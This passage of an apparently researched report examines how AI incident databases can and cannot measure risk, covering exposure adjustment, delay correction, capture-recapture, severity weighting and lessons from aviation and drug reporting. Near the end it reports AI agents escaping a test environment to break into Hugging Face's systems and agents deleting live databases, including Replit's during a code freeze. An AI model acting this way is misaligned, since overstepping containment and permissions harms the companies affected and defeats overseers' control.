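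A change in the reporting rules is a bigger problem. From 16 June 2025, companies no longer had to report some minor crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs and the damage was unlikely to exceed $1,000, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Minor crashes therefore became less likely to be reported partway through the comparison. At the 2024 rate, the 2025 mileage would have produced about 1,760 reports, so the new rule would have had to remove about 740 to explain the whole fall. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 percent of the earlier crashes too minor for most people to report, so the rule could have removed that many, and the 91 percent figure is too high.

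Nobody can calculate comparable rates for most other companies because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require them to disclose their mileage or fleet size. Cruise, for example, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study, but without its mileage, it is unclear whether the cars were dangerous or heavily used. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory mileage reports by month and location. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep its order unchanged, but it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

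### Comparing incidents with use across the industry

In a 2026 report on insurance for AI agents, Trout and colleagues tried to measure generative AI's harm relative to its use, much as crashes per mile does for cars. No single source covers the industry's harm or its use, so they built an index of each for 2023 to 2025. They set each data series to 1 in its first year, normally 2023, and averaged the series in each index.

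| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content notices, moderation actions and reports to NCMEC | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's banned accounts and reports to NCMEC | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, mostly in the US | Tokens (pieces of text or other data) that models processed |
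| | Business spending on access to AI models, counted twice |

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20 percent of their 2023 level. Trout and colleagues attribute the decline partly to more reliable technology and partly to users learning where it works well. They call the finding directional, not definitive.

Leaving out each data series in turn tests whether the decline from 2023 depends on any one source. The ratio for 2025 then ranges from 11 to 31 percent of its 2023 level. When each possible pair is also left out, the ratio falls in 44 of the 45 versions across both tests. The exception is the version without the AIID and the lawsuits, which leaves only data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of that data is missing for 2023, so the rise in this version is largely an artefact, and the companies' own records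 cannot confirm the decline. The finding therefore depends on public incidents and lawsuits, which are sensitive to what people choose to report.

Dividing documented incidents by exposure gives h × p, not h, so a falling ratio could mean that AI does less harm per use or that less of the harm becomes public. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, and that this outweighs the effect of greater press attention. If they are right, part of the decline is due to a fall in the share of incidents reported. Abraham and colleagues propose a model that would also correct for attention and late reports.

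The company data are biased in a different way, because a banned account or removed post may be a harm that the company prevented, and a company that invests in detection will find more of them. Trout and colleagues argue that this inflates the incident index, so the true decline could be steeper. Business spending grew 25-fold, but it is an imperfect measure of use because the amount of use a dollar buys varies. Token counts are also inflated, because reasoning models use many tokens for each answer and Google adds AI to its search results.

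The only comparison within a single company shows a decline much smaller than 80 percent. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about 12 percent. This comparison covers one year instead of two, and better detection may hide some improvement. Even so, the mix of data behind the 80 percent figure probably explains much of its size.

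The ratio also gives every incident the same weight. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They contrast a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with the wrongful death lawsuits of 2025. If so, total harm could grow faster than the number of incidents, even as incidents per use decline.

### Deliberate harm has no odometer

Each attempted fraud or cyberattack is an opportunity for harm. Criminals do not publish how many people they target, and many targets ignore a scam without reporting it. Mengesha and colleagues could classify neither deepfake investment scams nor AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms.

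For investment scams, even the harm is hard to count. Complaints to the FBI about all kinds of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's report for 2024 had no comparable section on AI. Victims often do not know whether a video was a deepfake. Older surveys suggest that about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud report it to the authorities or a consumer body, which would make the true number of victims about 20 times the reported number.

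Adjusting for exposure is harder, because the choice of denominator can reverse the result. Suppose scammers make 1 million attempts in one year and defraud 1,000 people, then use AI to make 10 million attempts the next year and defraud 3,000. The harm rate per attempt has fallen by 70 percent, but the rate per internet user has roughly tripled, because the number of users has hardly changed. Both rates are correct, but using the first would mean classing the trend as mitigating even though three times as many people lost money. If AI's main effect is to make attempts easier, a falling rate per attempt doesn't show that harm is falling.

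Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that scam attempts are growing faster than the number of victims. They base this on figures from security companies, such as a fourfold rise in detected deepfakes from 2023 to 2024. None of these figures measures scam attempts on US residents, so they declined to classify the trend.

Cyberattack counts are similarly hard to interpret. The telecoms company Verizon collects data on breaches from investigators, insurers and police. In its data, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the year to October 2025, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in who contributed data, and most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size. The data also do not show which attacks used AI.

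Few failed attacks appear in these records. At large financial firms, about 87 percent of recorded incidents were successful breaches in the first year, and 96 percent in the second. Mengesha and colleagues think firms usually handle failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators mainly after a breach. Counting the firms, perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 worldwide, would not show how often criminals attack each one.

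## Estimating what the databases miss

Statisticians often estimate totals from incomplete records, for example when they count infections or wild animals. Four of their methods could apply to AI incidents, and each relies on an assumption about the incidents that went unrecorded.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Delay correction | Incidents that a recent period will still gain | New reports arrive as late as past ones did |
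| Adjustment for use and attention | How far a count departs from what use and publicity would predict | The available measures of use and publicity are good ones |
| Bounds | The range of true values that the record allows | A limit on how many events are missing, or on how much reporting changed |
| Capture-recapture | Events missing from every list | The lists find events independently, and every event could reach each list |

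### Late reports

Delay correction estimates a month's total by dividing the number of incidents listed so far by the share a database has usually listed by that stage. Suppose a database usually lists 20 percent of a month's incidents by the end of that month and 60 percent a month later. At the end of June, it lists 24 incidents for May and 10 for June. The raw count falls from 24 to 10, but the corrected count rises from 40 (24 ÷ 0.6) to 50 (10 ÷ 0.2). The June estimate is fragile, because a single extra entry would raise it by five.

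The assumption of a stable delay failed when tested against the AI Index's totals. The first count for 2023 was about 83 percent of the 2023 total recorded a year later. If the first count for 2025 was equally complete, it should grow from 362 to about 438 within a year. It had already reached about 436 after six months, so the 2025 total will probably end up well above 438.

Abraham and colleagues use a more detailed version. They calculate the delay between each incident and its reports, discard negative delays and those over five years, and fit a distribution to the rest. For self-driving vehicles, the average delay was 170 days, but the fitted distribution implies a median of about 17, because a few cases took years to be reported. For deepfakes after 2021, the median was one day, and 97.7 percent of incidents were reported within four months. The correction therefore covers only the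 latest six months of vehicle data and the latest four months of deepfake data. It multiplies the most recent month's deepfake count by up to five.

This correction is probably too small. The median delay of one day suggests that the delay is measured only until an article appears, which leaves out the months an editor may take to find it. The 97.7 percent figure also covers only incidents already in the database, so a deepfake from 2024 that comes to light in 2028 cannot yet count as a long delay. Abraham and colleagues suggest that future models let the delay pattern change over time. Even a perfect correction for delay would miss incidents that nobody ever reports.

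### A model borrowed from public health

Abraham and colleagues' model corrects the count for delays, divides the result by a measure of exposure, and then allows for public attention. An algorithm then assigns each period to a phase, much as health agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Choosing a phase can be done with weaker data than calculating an exact rate, and governments can match each phase to a response, such as monitoring a rare harm or requiring reports of one that is spreading.

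Self-driving vehicles provide a check on the model, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues applied the same phase rules to the AIID's vehicle incidents and to the state's collision reports. The two series were in the same phase in 15 percent of the 85 months compared, against about 10 percent expected by chance. The monthly numbers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20.

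The two series even moved in opposite directions when Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the AIID's vehicle series rose because the case drew heavy coverage. The two series are not fully comparable, since the AIID covers other states, includes some Tesla cases and is not meant to list every minor collision in California. But anyone relying on the AIID alone would have seen an apparent rise in risk when Cruise's cars had largely left the road.

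The AIID listed 39 vehicle incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, while cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate seemed to fall over that period, but a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27 percent of the time, so dividing by mileage did not settle whether the rate was really falling.

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues therefore measured the popularity of eight free deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the stars that users had given each tool and halved a star's weight every two years. For attention, they used worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". A regression then predicts the number of incidents in each month:

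log(expected incidents) = constant + time trend + effect of attention + log(exposure)

The paper defines "excess risk" as the gap between the logarithms of the observed and expected numbers of incidents. A month with 12 incidents has positive excess risk if the model predicts six. A second algorithm, which looks for lasting shifts, detected a rise in excess risk in March 2022. The excess stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023. The finding held with different values for the rate at which stars lose weight and for several other settings.

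A robust shift in this series does not necessarily mean that the danger of deepfakes changed. The prediction already includes a time trend, so the excess shows only departures from that trend. Stars reflect programmers' interest in free tools, while fraudsters may use commercial ones. Searches are also an awkward control, because a shocking deepfake makes people search for the word, so adjusting for searches can remove some of the harm the model is meant to measure. The effect of attention is also very uncertain. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 percent fewer to four times as many.

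The choice of exposure measure matters most at the end of the series. From February to September 2025, the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, yet the excess was close to its long-run average because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the index had outgrown the incidents. Their full rules class the phase since March 2022 as endemic and mitigated, but they judged it unmitigated because nobody has shown that any intervention produced a lasting reduction.

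They conclude that such models cannot determine risk by themselves, and recommend that expert panels combine their output with knowledge of the industry. To illustrate, they read the AIID's vehicle reports and picked out Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's launch and exit. This is a weak test, since anyone who follows the industry would already know about these events.

### Bounds on the trend

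Even when nobody can estimate the reporting probability, the record can still rule out some rates of growth. True growth in harmful events from 2024 to 2025 is the AIID's 1.55-fold growth divided by the factor by which the reporting probability changed. If that factor could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the true change lies between a 22 percent fall (1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.78) and a 3.1-fold increase (1.55 ÷ 0.5).

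If we assume that the reporting probability changed by no more than 20 percent in either direction, the range narrows, and harmful events grew between 1.3-fold and 1.9-fold. Harmful events increased unless the reporting probability rose by at least 55 percent. That increase would not necessarily mean more harm per use, which also depends on how quickly use grew.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose two more tools for incident data but do not apply either to real incidents. They ask whether an AI system's failures cause harm more often when the system acts with little human oversight. Incident databases could give a misleading answer because they over-represent conspicuous events.

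The economist Charles Manski developed the first tool, which calculates the result twice, using the lowest and then the highest values the missing data could take. Suppose 100 incidents happened and a database listed 60, of which 45 involved highly automated systems. The true share is 45 percent if none of the 40 missing incidents involved such systems, and 85 percent if all of them did. The range is 40 points wide because 40 percent of the incidents are missing. If 94 percent were missing, as in the median study of drug side effects, the range would be 94 points wide and almost useless. Manski's bounds require no assumption about which incidents go missing, but calculating them requires knowing the proportion missing, which nobody knows for AI incidents.

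The second tool, the E-value, tests whether some hidden factor could explain a difference. Suppose failures of highly automated systems are three times as likely to do harm as failures of other systems. The reason might be that companies in dangerous industries automate more. The E-value shows how strong such a factor would have to be:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, which is 3 in this example, so E is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. A hidden factor tied equally strongly to automation and harm would have to multiply the chance of each by at least 5.4 to explain the whole difference.

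However, a high E-value is only weak evidence against reporting bias. If journalists were three times as likely to cover harm from a highly automated system, the database could show a ratio of three even with no real difference in harm. Reporting bias could therefore produce this ratio much more easily than the E-value of 5.4 suggests.

### Overlap between lists

Capture-recapture is best known as a way to count animals. Biologists mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. Lists of incidents can take the place of the two catches. Let N be the true number of events, a the number on list A, b the number on list B and m the number on both. If the lists find events independently, list A should hold the same share of list B's events as it does of all events:

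m / b = a / N, so N = (a × b) / m

Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150 and they share 60. List A holds 40 percent of list B's incidents (60 out of 150), so its 200 incidents should be 40 percent of all incidents, which would make the total 500. The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, which leaves 210 that are on neither list.

The AIID, AIAAIC and AIM all index similar public reports, as Paeth and colleagues note, so they are not independent in this way. An event that makes the news may appear in all three, while events that no journalist hears about rarely appear in any. The lists therefore share more events than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low.

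As an extreme example, suppose 1,000 harmful events occur, the press covers 200, and each of two databases independently records 60 percent of those. Each list has 120 events and they share 72, so the formula gives 120 × 120 ÷ 72 = 200. That is the correct number of events in the news, but it omits the other 800, and a researcher could not detect the error from the lists alone.

Copying between lists, such as AIAAIC's submissions to the AIID, has a similar effect. In the first example, list A might have copied 25 of the 60 shared incidents from list B and not found them otherwise. Without those 25, list A would have 175 incidents and share 35 with list B, and the estimate would rise from 500 to 750.

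Matching errors can push the estimate up. If researchers failed to recognise half of the 60 shared incidents, they would calculate a total of 1,000 instead of 500. Such misses are likely because AIM tends to split long-running stories. Differences in scope also make them likely, since AIAAIC lists controversies that the AIID would reject. To build its merged set of incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* used a language model with instructions to keep two records apart when a match was uncertain, because a wrong merger erases an incident. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but any matches it missed would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

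The published overlap figures are too rough to use. The merged set has 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 found only in AIM. The AIID probably had about 1,550 incidents when the researchers collected the data. If AIAAIC had 1,500, the two would share about 180 and the formula would give roughly 13,000 incidents. If AIAAIC had 2,000, they would share about 680 and the estimate would be about 4,600. The estimate therefore varies almost threefold depending on the size of one list, before accounting for the databases' shared dependence on news.

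Researchers can use more than two lists and divide events into groups that may differ in how likely they are to be reported. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) takes this approach, estimating both the unseen incidents and the total deaths in each group. A similar study of AI incidents could treat car crashes and deepfake frauds separately. However, the data would still contain no events that every list had missed, so the estimate of how many were missed would depend on an assumption that researchers cannot test with the lists.

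### A test on agents' logs

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture where the true count was known. An AI agent's logs can lose records, so an auditor may want to know how many actions are missing from all of them. In the main experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate ledger counted every action. The three data sources were two activity logs, which recorded actions as they happened, and the system's final state, including its outgoing messages. During each run, Theodoro shut down the components that forwarded both activity logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later.

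Theodoro compared the actions in either of two activity logs with those visible in the final state, and used the two-list formula to estimate the total number of actions in each run. On average, 6.8 percent of a run's actions appeared in none of the three sources. The 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. The estimate was typically off by about four actions, compared with 22 for a count of all recorded actions. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop that ran the test. If those runs count as failures, the success rate is 269 out of 300, or 89.7 percent, so it is unclear whether the method met the study's 90 percent standard.

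The table shows how the method failed under other conditions. Theodoro produced the first four failures by deleting records from complete logs, and the fifth by leaving the final state out of the main experiment. The last column suggests the closest equivalent in incident data.

| Problem | Intervals containing the true count | Equivalent in incident databases |
|---|---|---|
| Matching actions by their effects instead of an exact ID | 89% for office tasks, 40% for infrastructure tasks | Matching incidents by similar titles and dates |
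| A tool that ran many actions, logged as one | 76% | One entry for a campaign with hundreds of deepfakes |
| 20% more loss among actions invisible in the final state | 19% | News coverage that misses private harms |
| Loss of 12 consecutive actions at a time | 56% | Missing most of a country's incidents because no editor reads the language |
| Using only the two activity logs, which the same outage affected | 4% | Databases that all rely on the press |

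Theodoro stresses that the estimates gave no sign of these failures. Five of the study's six conditions for using the method require avoiding the five problems. The sixth is that no reliable counter of every action exists, since a counter would make an estimate unnecessary. Someone has to check the conditions by examining how the logs work. The main experiment used one test system and replayed sessions, so it does not show how often real companies would meet the conditions. The three incident databases clearly do not meet them, because most of their records share no exact ID and all three depend on the press.

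### What only new data can supply

A source that does not depend on journalists would make the overlap between lists more informative. Insurance claims might work if researchers could match them to incidents and if news coverage did not prompt the claims. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents to AIM directly, and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. If the OECD labels the source of each event, researchers could compare court cases with news stories, although harms that appear in neither would still be missed.

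Measures of exposure must come largely from the organisations that run AI systems. Srivastava and Sah ask for the number of deployments behind each set of incidents, and for logs of failures caught before they did harm. Without these logs, nobody can calculate how often a failure leads to harm. Abraham and colleagues recommend checking their phases against companies' internal incident records, verified claims and audits.

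An audit of randomly chosen cases could also measure the reporting probability. Suppose a lender makes 5 million automated decisions a year, and auditors examine 10,000 at random and find 20 that wrongly harmed an applicant. That implies about 10,000 such decisions a year, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 6,000 to 15,000. If the databases list three of them, the reporting probability is about 0.03 percent. The result would apply only to that lender, and the auditors would need access to its records and a reliable way to tell which decisions were wrong.

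## Arguments from incident counts to risk

Some people see the steep rise in incident counts since 2023 as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous, while others might reply that a few hundred cases among billions of uses show how safe it is. Part of the disagreement is about the word "risk", which can mean the chance that a single use does harm, the total harm in a year or the chance of a catastrophe. Each of the five arguments below needs at least one premise that cannot be drawn from incident counts.

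### Counts are rising, so AI is becoming more dangerous

*The Watchtower Imperative* comes close to this argument. It sets the AI Index's totals beside the security company CrowdStrike's figure of an 89 percent yearly rise in attacks by adversaries using AI. It concludes that the rising curves signal "a widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity", meaning that companies are releasing AI systems faster than anyone can check them.

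The argument from rising counts to rising danger assumes that harmful events are increasing along with documented ones. Better reporting could alone explain the AIID's growth from 2024 to 2025 only if the chance of an event being listed rose by at least 55 percent. That is possible, but reports of AI-generated abuse material and court rulings on false citations also rose steeply, so an increase in total harm is likely but not certain.

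The argument also assumes that more harmful events mean more dangerous AI. That is true if "dangerous" means total harm to society, but not if it means a user's risk in each conversation or car ride.

The conclusion about assurance needs evidence other than incident counts, because incidents could rise with use even if testing kept pace. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites findings that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they have in production, and that only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the US drug regulator have a plan for surveillance after release. These figures are direct evidence of a gap in assurance, but each describes a single point in time, so they don't show that the gap is widening.

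### Counts rise only because use and press attention do

The opposite argument is that the count has risen for reasons other than rising risk, so risk has not increased. Trout and colleagues provide the best figures for this argument. Between 2023 and 2025, AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled while business spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7 percent of their 2023 level. McGregor also writes that companies' technologies are "broadly getting safer". But neither claims that total risk has stopped rising, and Trout and colleagues warn that their ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk.

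Growth in use is easily large enough to explain the count, but it may not be the only cause. The harm rate could have risen for one kind of system, such as AI agents, while falling for others.

Even if wider use of AI explained the whole increase in incidents, total harm would still have risen, as in the estimates for chatbot conversations about suicide. The growing number of victims matters to a regulator or a hospital whatever the cause.

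A defender of the argument could answer that AI sometimes replaces something worse. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents. At the rates Waymo has published, 100 million driverless miles would result in about 67 injury crashes, compared with 377 for human drivers. If robotaxis replaced human driving mile for mile, an incident database would gain up to 67 entries even though there were 310 fewer injury crashes. This answer works for driving, where there is a human benchmark, but it is much less convincing for deepfake fraud, which at best replaces another kind of fraud.

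### Most failures go unreported, so the danger is far greater than it looks

*The Watchtower Imperative* also calls the published totals "severe underestimates". There is good evidence that the databases miss a great deal, including dozens of court rulings on false citations for every related AIID entry. One reason the paper gives, high legal thresholds for reporting, is weak because these thresholds govern what companies must tell the authorities, while the AIID takes its cases from public sources. The other, that companies have commercial motives for silence, is more relevant.

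Underreporting makes incident counts understate the level of harm, but it distorts the trend only if the share of events that go unreported changes. If a database lists 200 incidents one year and 300 the next, and the same share went unreported in both years, then actual incidents also rose by 50%.

| Share of harmful events listed | True number, first year | True number, second year | True growth |
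|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in both years | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 5% in both years | 4,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5%, then 7.5% | 4,000 | 4,000 | None |
| 5%, then 3% | 4,000 | 10,000 | 150% |

In the second row, the true number is 20 times the count in both years, but the growth rate is the same as in the first row. Mengesha and colleagues compare periods because any bias that stays constant cancels out. Someone can therefore believe that the databases miss 95 percent of harmful events and that harm is falling. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls the counts severe underestimates and treats their growth as real. Together these claims require the assumption that the missing share has stayed roughly constant.

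"Far greater danger" also implies that the missing events are about as serious as the listed ones. Journalists prefer dramatic cases, so the typical missing event may well be milder, such as a false citation that a judge dealt with in a single sentence. But serious events can be missed too. In the hospital studies of drug side effects, doctors failed to report about 95 percent of serious reactions.

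### A few hundred incidents among billions of uses show that AI is safe

Trout and colleagues also compare incidents with use, but they do not draw this argument's conclusion. They point out that nobody knows how often AI fails inside businesses, where concern for reputation discourages people from disclosing failures.

Dividing documented incidents by all uses of AI gives a rate that could be far lower than the rate of harmful events, because many events may go undocumented. If people used AI a billion times a day, the AIID's 362 incidents for 2025 would amount to about one per billion uses. But if the AIID listed only one harmful event in 10,000, there would have been about 3.6 million such events, or one for every 100,000 uses. The incident and usage counts also cover different things, because a single entry can stand for thousands of victims and many entries concern face recognition or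 cars rather than chatbots.

A low incident count is good evidence that a harm is rare if the harm is hard to hide. If a driverless bus killed its passengers, for example, the news would almost certainly reach at least one database. The same reasoning does not apply to biased credit scores or emotional dependence on a chatbot, which can easily go unreported, so low counts cannot establish that AI in general is safe.

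A few years without a catastrophe do not rule out a substantial risk of one. Three years would pass without a catastrophe 97 percent of the time if the annual chance were 1 percent, and 73 percent of the time if it were 10 percent. Aviation has a milder version of this problem. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that changes in their rate may come too late to show whether new equipment has made flying safer, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009).

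### Severity

Counts also weight every incident equally. A fake online shop that cheats its customers adds one to the total, and so does the suicide of a 14-year-old. An AI disaster that killed 10,000 people would have raised the AIID's total for 2025 from 362 to 363.

Rare disasters can account for much of the risk. Suppose AI causes 1,000 small incidents a year that cost $100,000 each, for a total of $100 million. Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. The disaster's expected cost is also $100 million a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 the record would contain only the small incidents.

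Trout and colleagues worry that one loss could exceed all the others combined. Insurers need reserves to cover the worst losses, and selling more policies would no longer spread the risk. They think the worst incidents are becoming more costly, and cite Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google over false claims in its AI search results. The company says the false claims cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A few prominent lawsuits are weak evidence of a trend, though, and any such trend would apply only to generative AI. The AIID's deadliest entries include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and did not involve generative AI.

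The OECD's higher grades, the MIT tracker's harm ratings and Mengesha and colleagues' estimates of the harms behind each entry are all attempts to record severity. Combining such ratings into one total requires deciding how many frauds count as much as one death. The table shows two imaginary years and two possible values for that number.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
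| Frauds | 300 | 360 | +20% |
| Deaths | 5 | 2 | −60% |
| Simple count | 305 | 362 | +19% |
| Total if a death counts as 10 frauds | 350 | 380 | +9% |
| Total if a death counts as 100 frauds | 800 | 560 | −30% |

Whether the year got better or worse depends on how the incidents are weighted. Insurers can avoid part of this problem by measuring losses in money, but a wrongful arrest or a sexual deepfake has no obvious price. News reports often leave out how badly people were hurt, and in many of the most serious cases, people still dispute whether the AI contributed to a death.

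A weighted total can depend on very few entries. Two entries account for nearly all of the harmful chatbot conversations that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the AIID for 2025. Weighting avoids exaggerating the importance of minor incidents, as a simple count does, but the total may then mostly reflect someone's guess about the largest ones. Publishing deaths, injuries and financial losses separately is safer.

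### Many small incidents foretell a catastrophe

The argument from incident counts to risk comes from workplace safety. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Herbert Heinrich studied accidents at around 1,500 organisations and concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. These figures, drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top, became one of the best-known ideas in the field. Safety managers took them to mean that the ratio is roughly fixed, so many small accidents mean a serious one is due. They also concluded that small and serious accidents have the same causes, so preventing small ones also prevents serious ones.

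Heinrich's original data no longer exist, and later studies have found different ratios. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a study of seven multinational companies published by the American Society of Safety Professionals, confirmed that minor injuries are more common than serious ones but found no constant ratio between them. Reducing minor injuries also did not reduce deaths in proportion. In the US, the rate of recorded non-fatal injuries fell by 51 percent over 15 years, while the death rate fell by 25.5 percent.

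The causes differed as well. The researchers compared 55 cases that had killed or seriously injured someone, or easily could have, with 35 that had no such potential. Life-saving rules, such as those for working at height, had broken down in 42 percent of the first group and none of the second. A company could therefore prevent hundreds of back strains without making a fatal fall any less likely.

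The best evidence for a weaker version of the triangle comes from mining. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether incidents in one year predicted a death in the next.

| Each additional incident at a mine | Odds of a fatal year afterwards | After allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
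|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | No clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | No clear effect |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Much of the apparent link between small incidents and deaths came from exposure, because larger mines have more working hours and so more accidents of every kind. A smaller link remained for the most severe injuries and for events without injury, so small incidents carry some information about risk. The shape of the triangle also depended on how Yorio and Moore sorted the injuries. In the first column, injuries that cost no working days predicted deaths better than injuries that did, the reverse of what the triangle implies. When they grouped mines by total days lost instead, the risk of death rose steadily with severity.

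Neither study provides much evidence about catastrophes. The seven-company study deliberately excluded disasters with several deaths, and Yorio and Moore counted a year with many deaths the same as a year with one. Mines also change slowly, whereas Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. A ratio based on last year's agents may therefore be out of date by the time anyone measures it.

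Looking for precursors is more useful, which the seven-company study defines as high-risk situations where the controls are missing, ineffective or ignored. The study found that 21 percent of reported cases could realistically have led to death or serious injury, ranging from 10 to 36 percent across companies. It suggests marking those cases in the injury log. Most logs record a foot broken by stepping on a rock the same way as one broken by a forklift, though only the forklift could easily have killed someone.

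Some incidents of AI agents misbehaving meet this definition. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, the barriers around the test environment failed. Any scenario in which people lose control of an AI system would involve a similar failure. The cases in which an agent deleted a company's live database are precursors of larger data losses, because the agent had permission to do damage and nothing stopped it. Deepfake scams and fake shops have little to do with either danger. Agent cases are a small share of the AIID's entries, so the overall count is a poor guide to these dangers.

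The precursors are good reasons to strengthen containment, but they can't support a forecast of how likely something worse is. Suppose agents escape from tests 20 times a year. If one escape in 1,000 would end in disaster, the yearly risk is about 2 percent. If it is one in a million, the risk is about 0.002 percent. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, because the answer depends on what the agent would try to do, what it could do and how quickly people would stop it. Companies also repair weaknesses after an escape, so a safer year could follow one with many discovered escapes, but more capable agents could do more damage with the same opportunity.

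### How aviation and drug regulators read their own reports

Two large American reporting systems, both much older than the AI databases, warn users not to treat their counts as rates. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976, collects confidential accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff. NASA runs it with funding from the FAA, the aviation regulator. The FAA says that filing a report depends on whether people know about the system, what motivates them and how serious the event seems. It therefore advises that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

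Incident counts can change for reasons other than risk. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 percent. The pandemic had sharply reduced air traffic, so the fall does not show that flying became 39 percent safer. Counts can also rise because reporting gets easier. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, describes how a new programme for air traffic controllers led them to file far more reports than before.

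It is hard to turn people's reports into a reliable rate, even in aviation, where flights are carefully recorded. From 2001 to 2004, NASA tried to measure incident rates directly by surveying more than 29,000 pilots. It asked how many hours and flights they had flown and how many incidents they had seen, which covers both exposure and harm. The National Research Council later found the survey so poorly designed in several respects that nobody should use it to measure rates or trends (Wood, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, 2009).

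NASA uses the ASRS reports to find hazards. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and if it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever can fix it. A 2023 alert concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met its standards, but that it would enlarge the painted "X" on a closed area and move it closer to the runway edge. By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts. NASA does not verify the reports. *ASRS Database Online* describes the written accounts, not the totals, as an exceptionally rich source for research and training.

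The US drug regulator, the FDA, attaches similar warnings to its database of adverse events, which are unwelcome medical events in people who have taken a drug. The database contains duplicates and unverified claims, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the event, because the patient's illness or another medicine may have caused it. The FDA says nobody can use the reports to estimate how often a reaction occurs.

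Dal Pan's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* nevertheless describes the database as one of the FDA's main tools for monitoring drugs after approval. The FDA uses it to detect signals, which are early hints that a drug may be causing a particular problem, and specialists then investigate them. The AIID is in a weaker position than either system because most of its information comes second-hand from journalists. Since the FDA cannot calculate rates from reports by doctors and drug companies, it is probably not possible to calculate them from news reports either.

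### What counts and entries can support

A single well-documented incident can prove that a harm is possible. The deletion of a live database by Replit's agent during a code freeze showed that an instruction to change nothing is not a sufficient safeguard. The AIID also lists allegations, so someone has to read the sources before treating an entry as proof.

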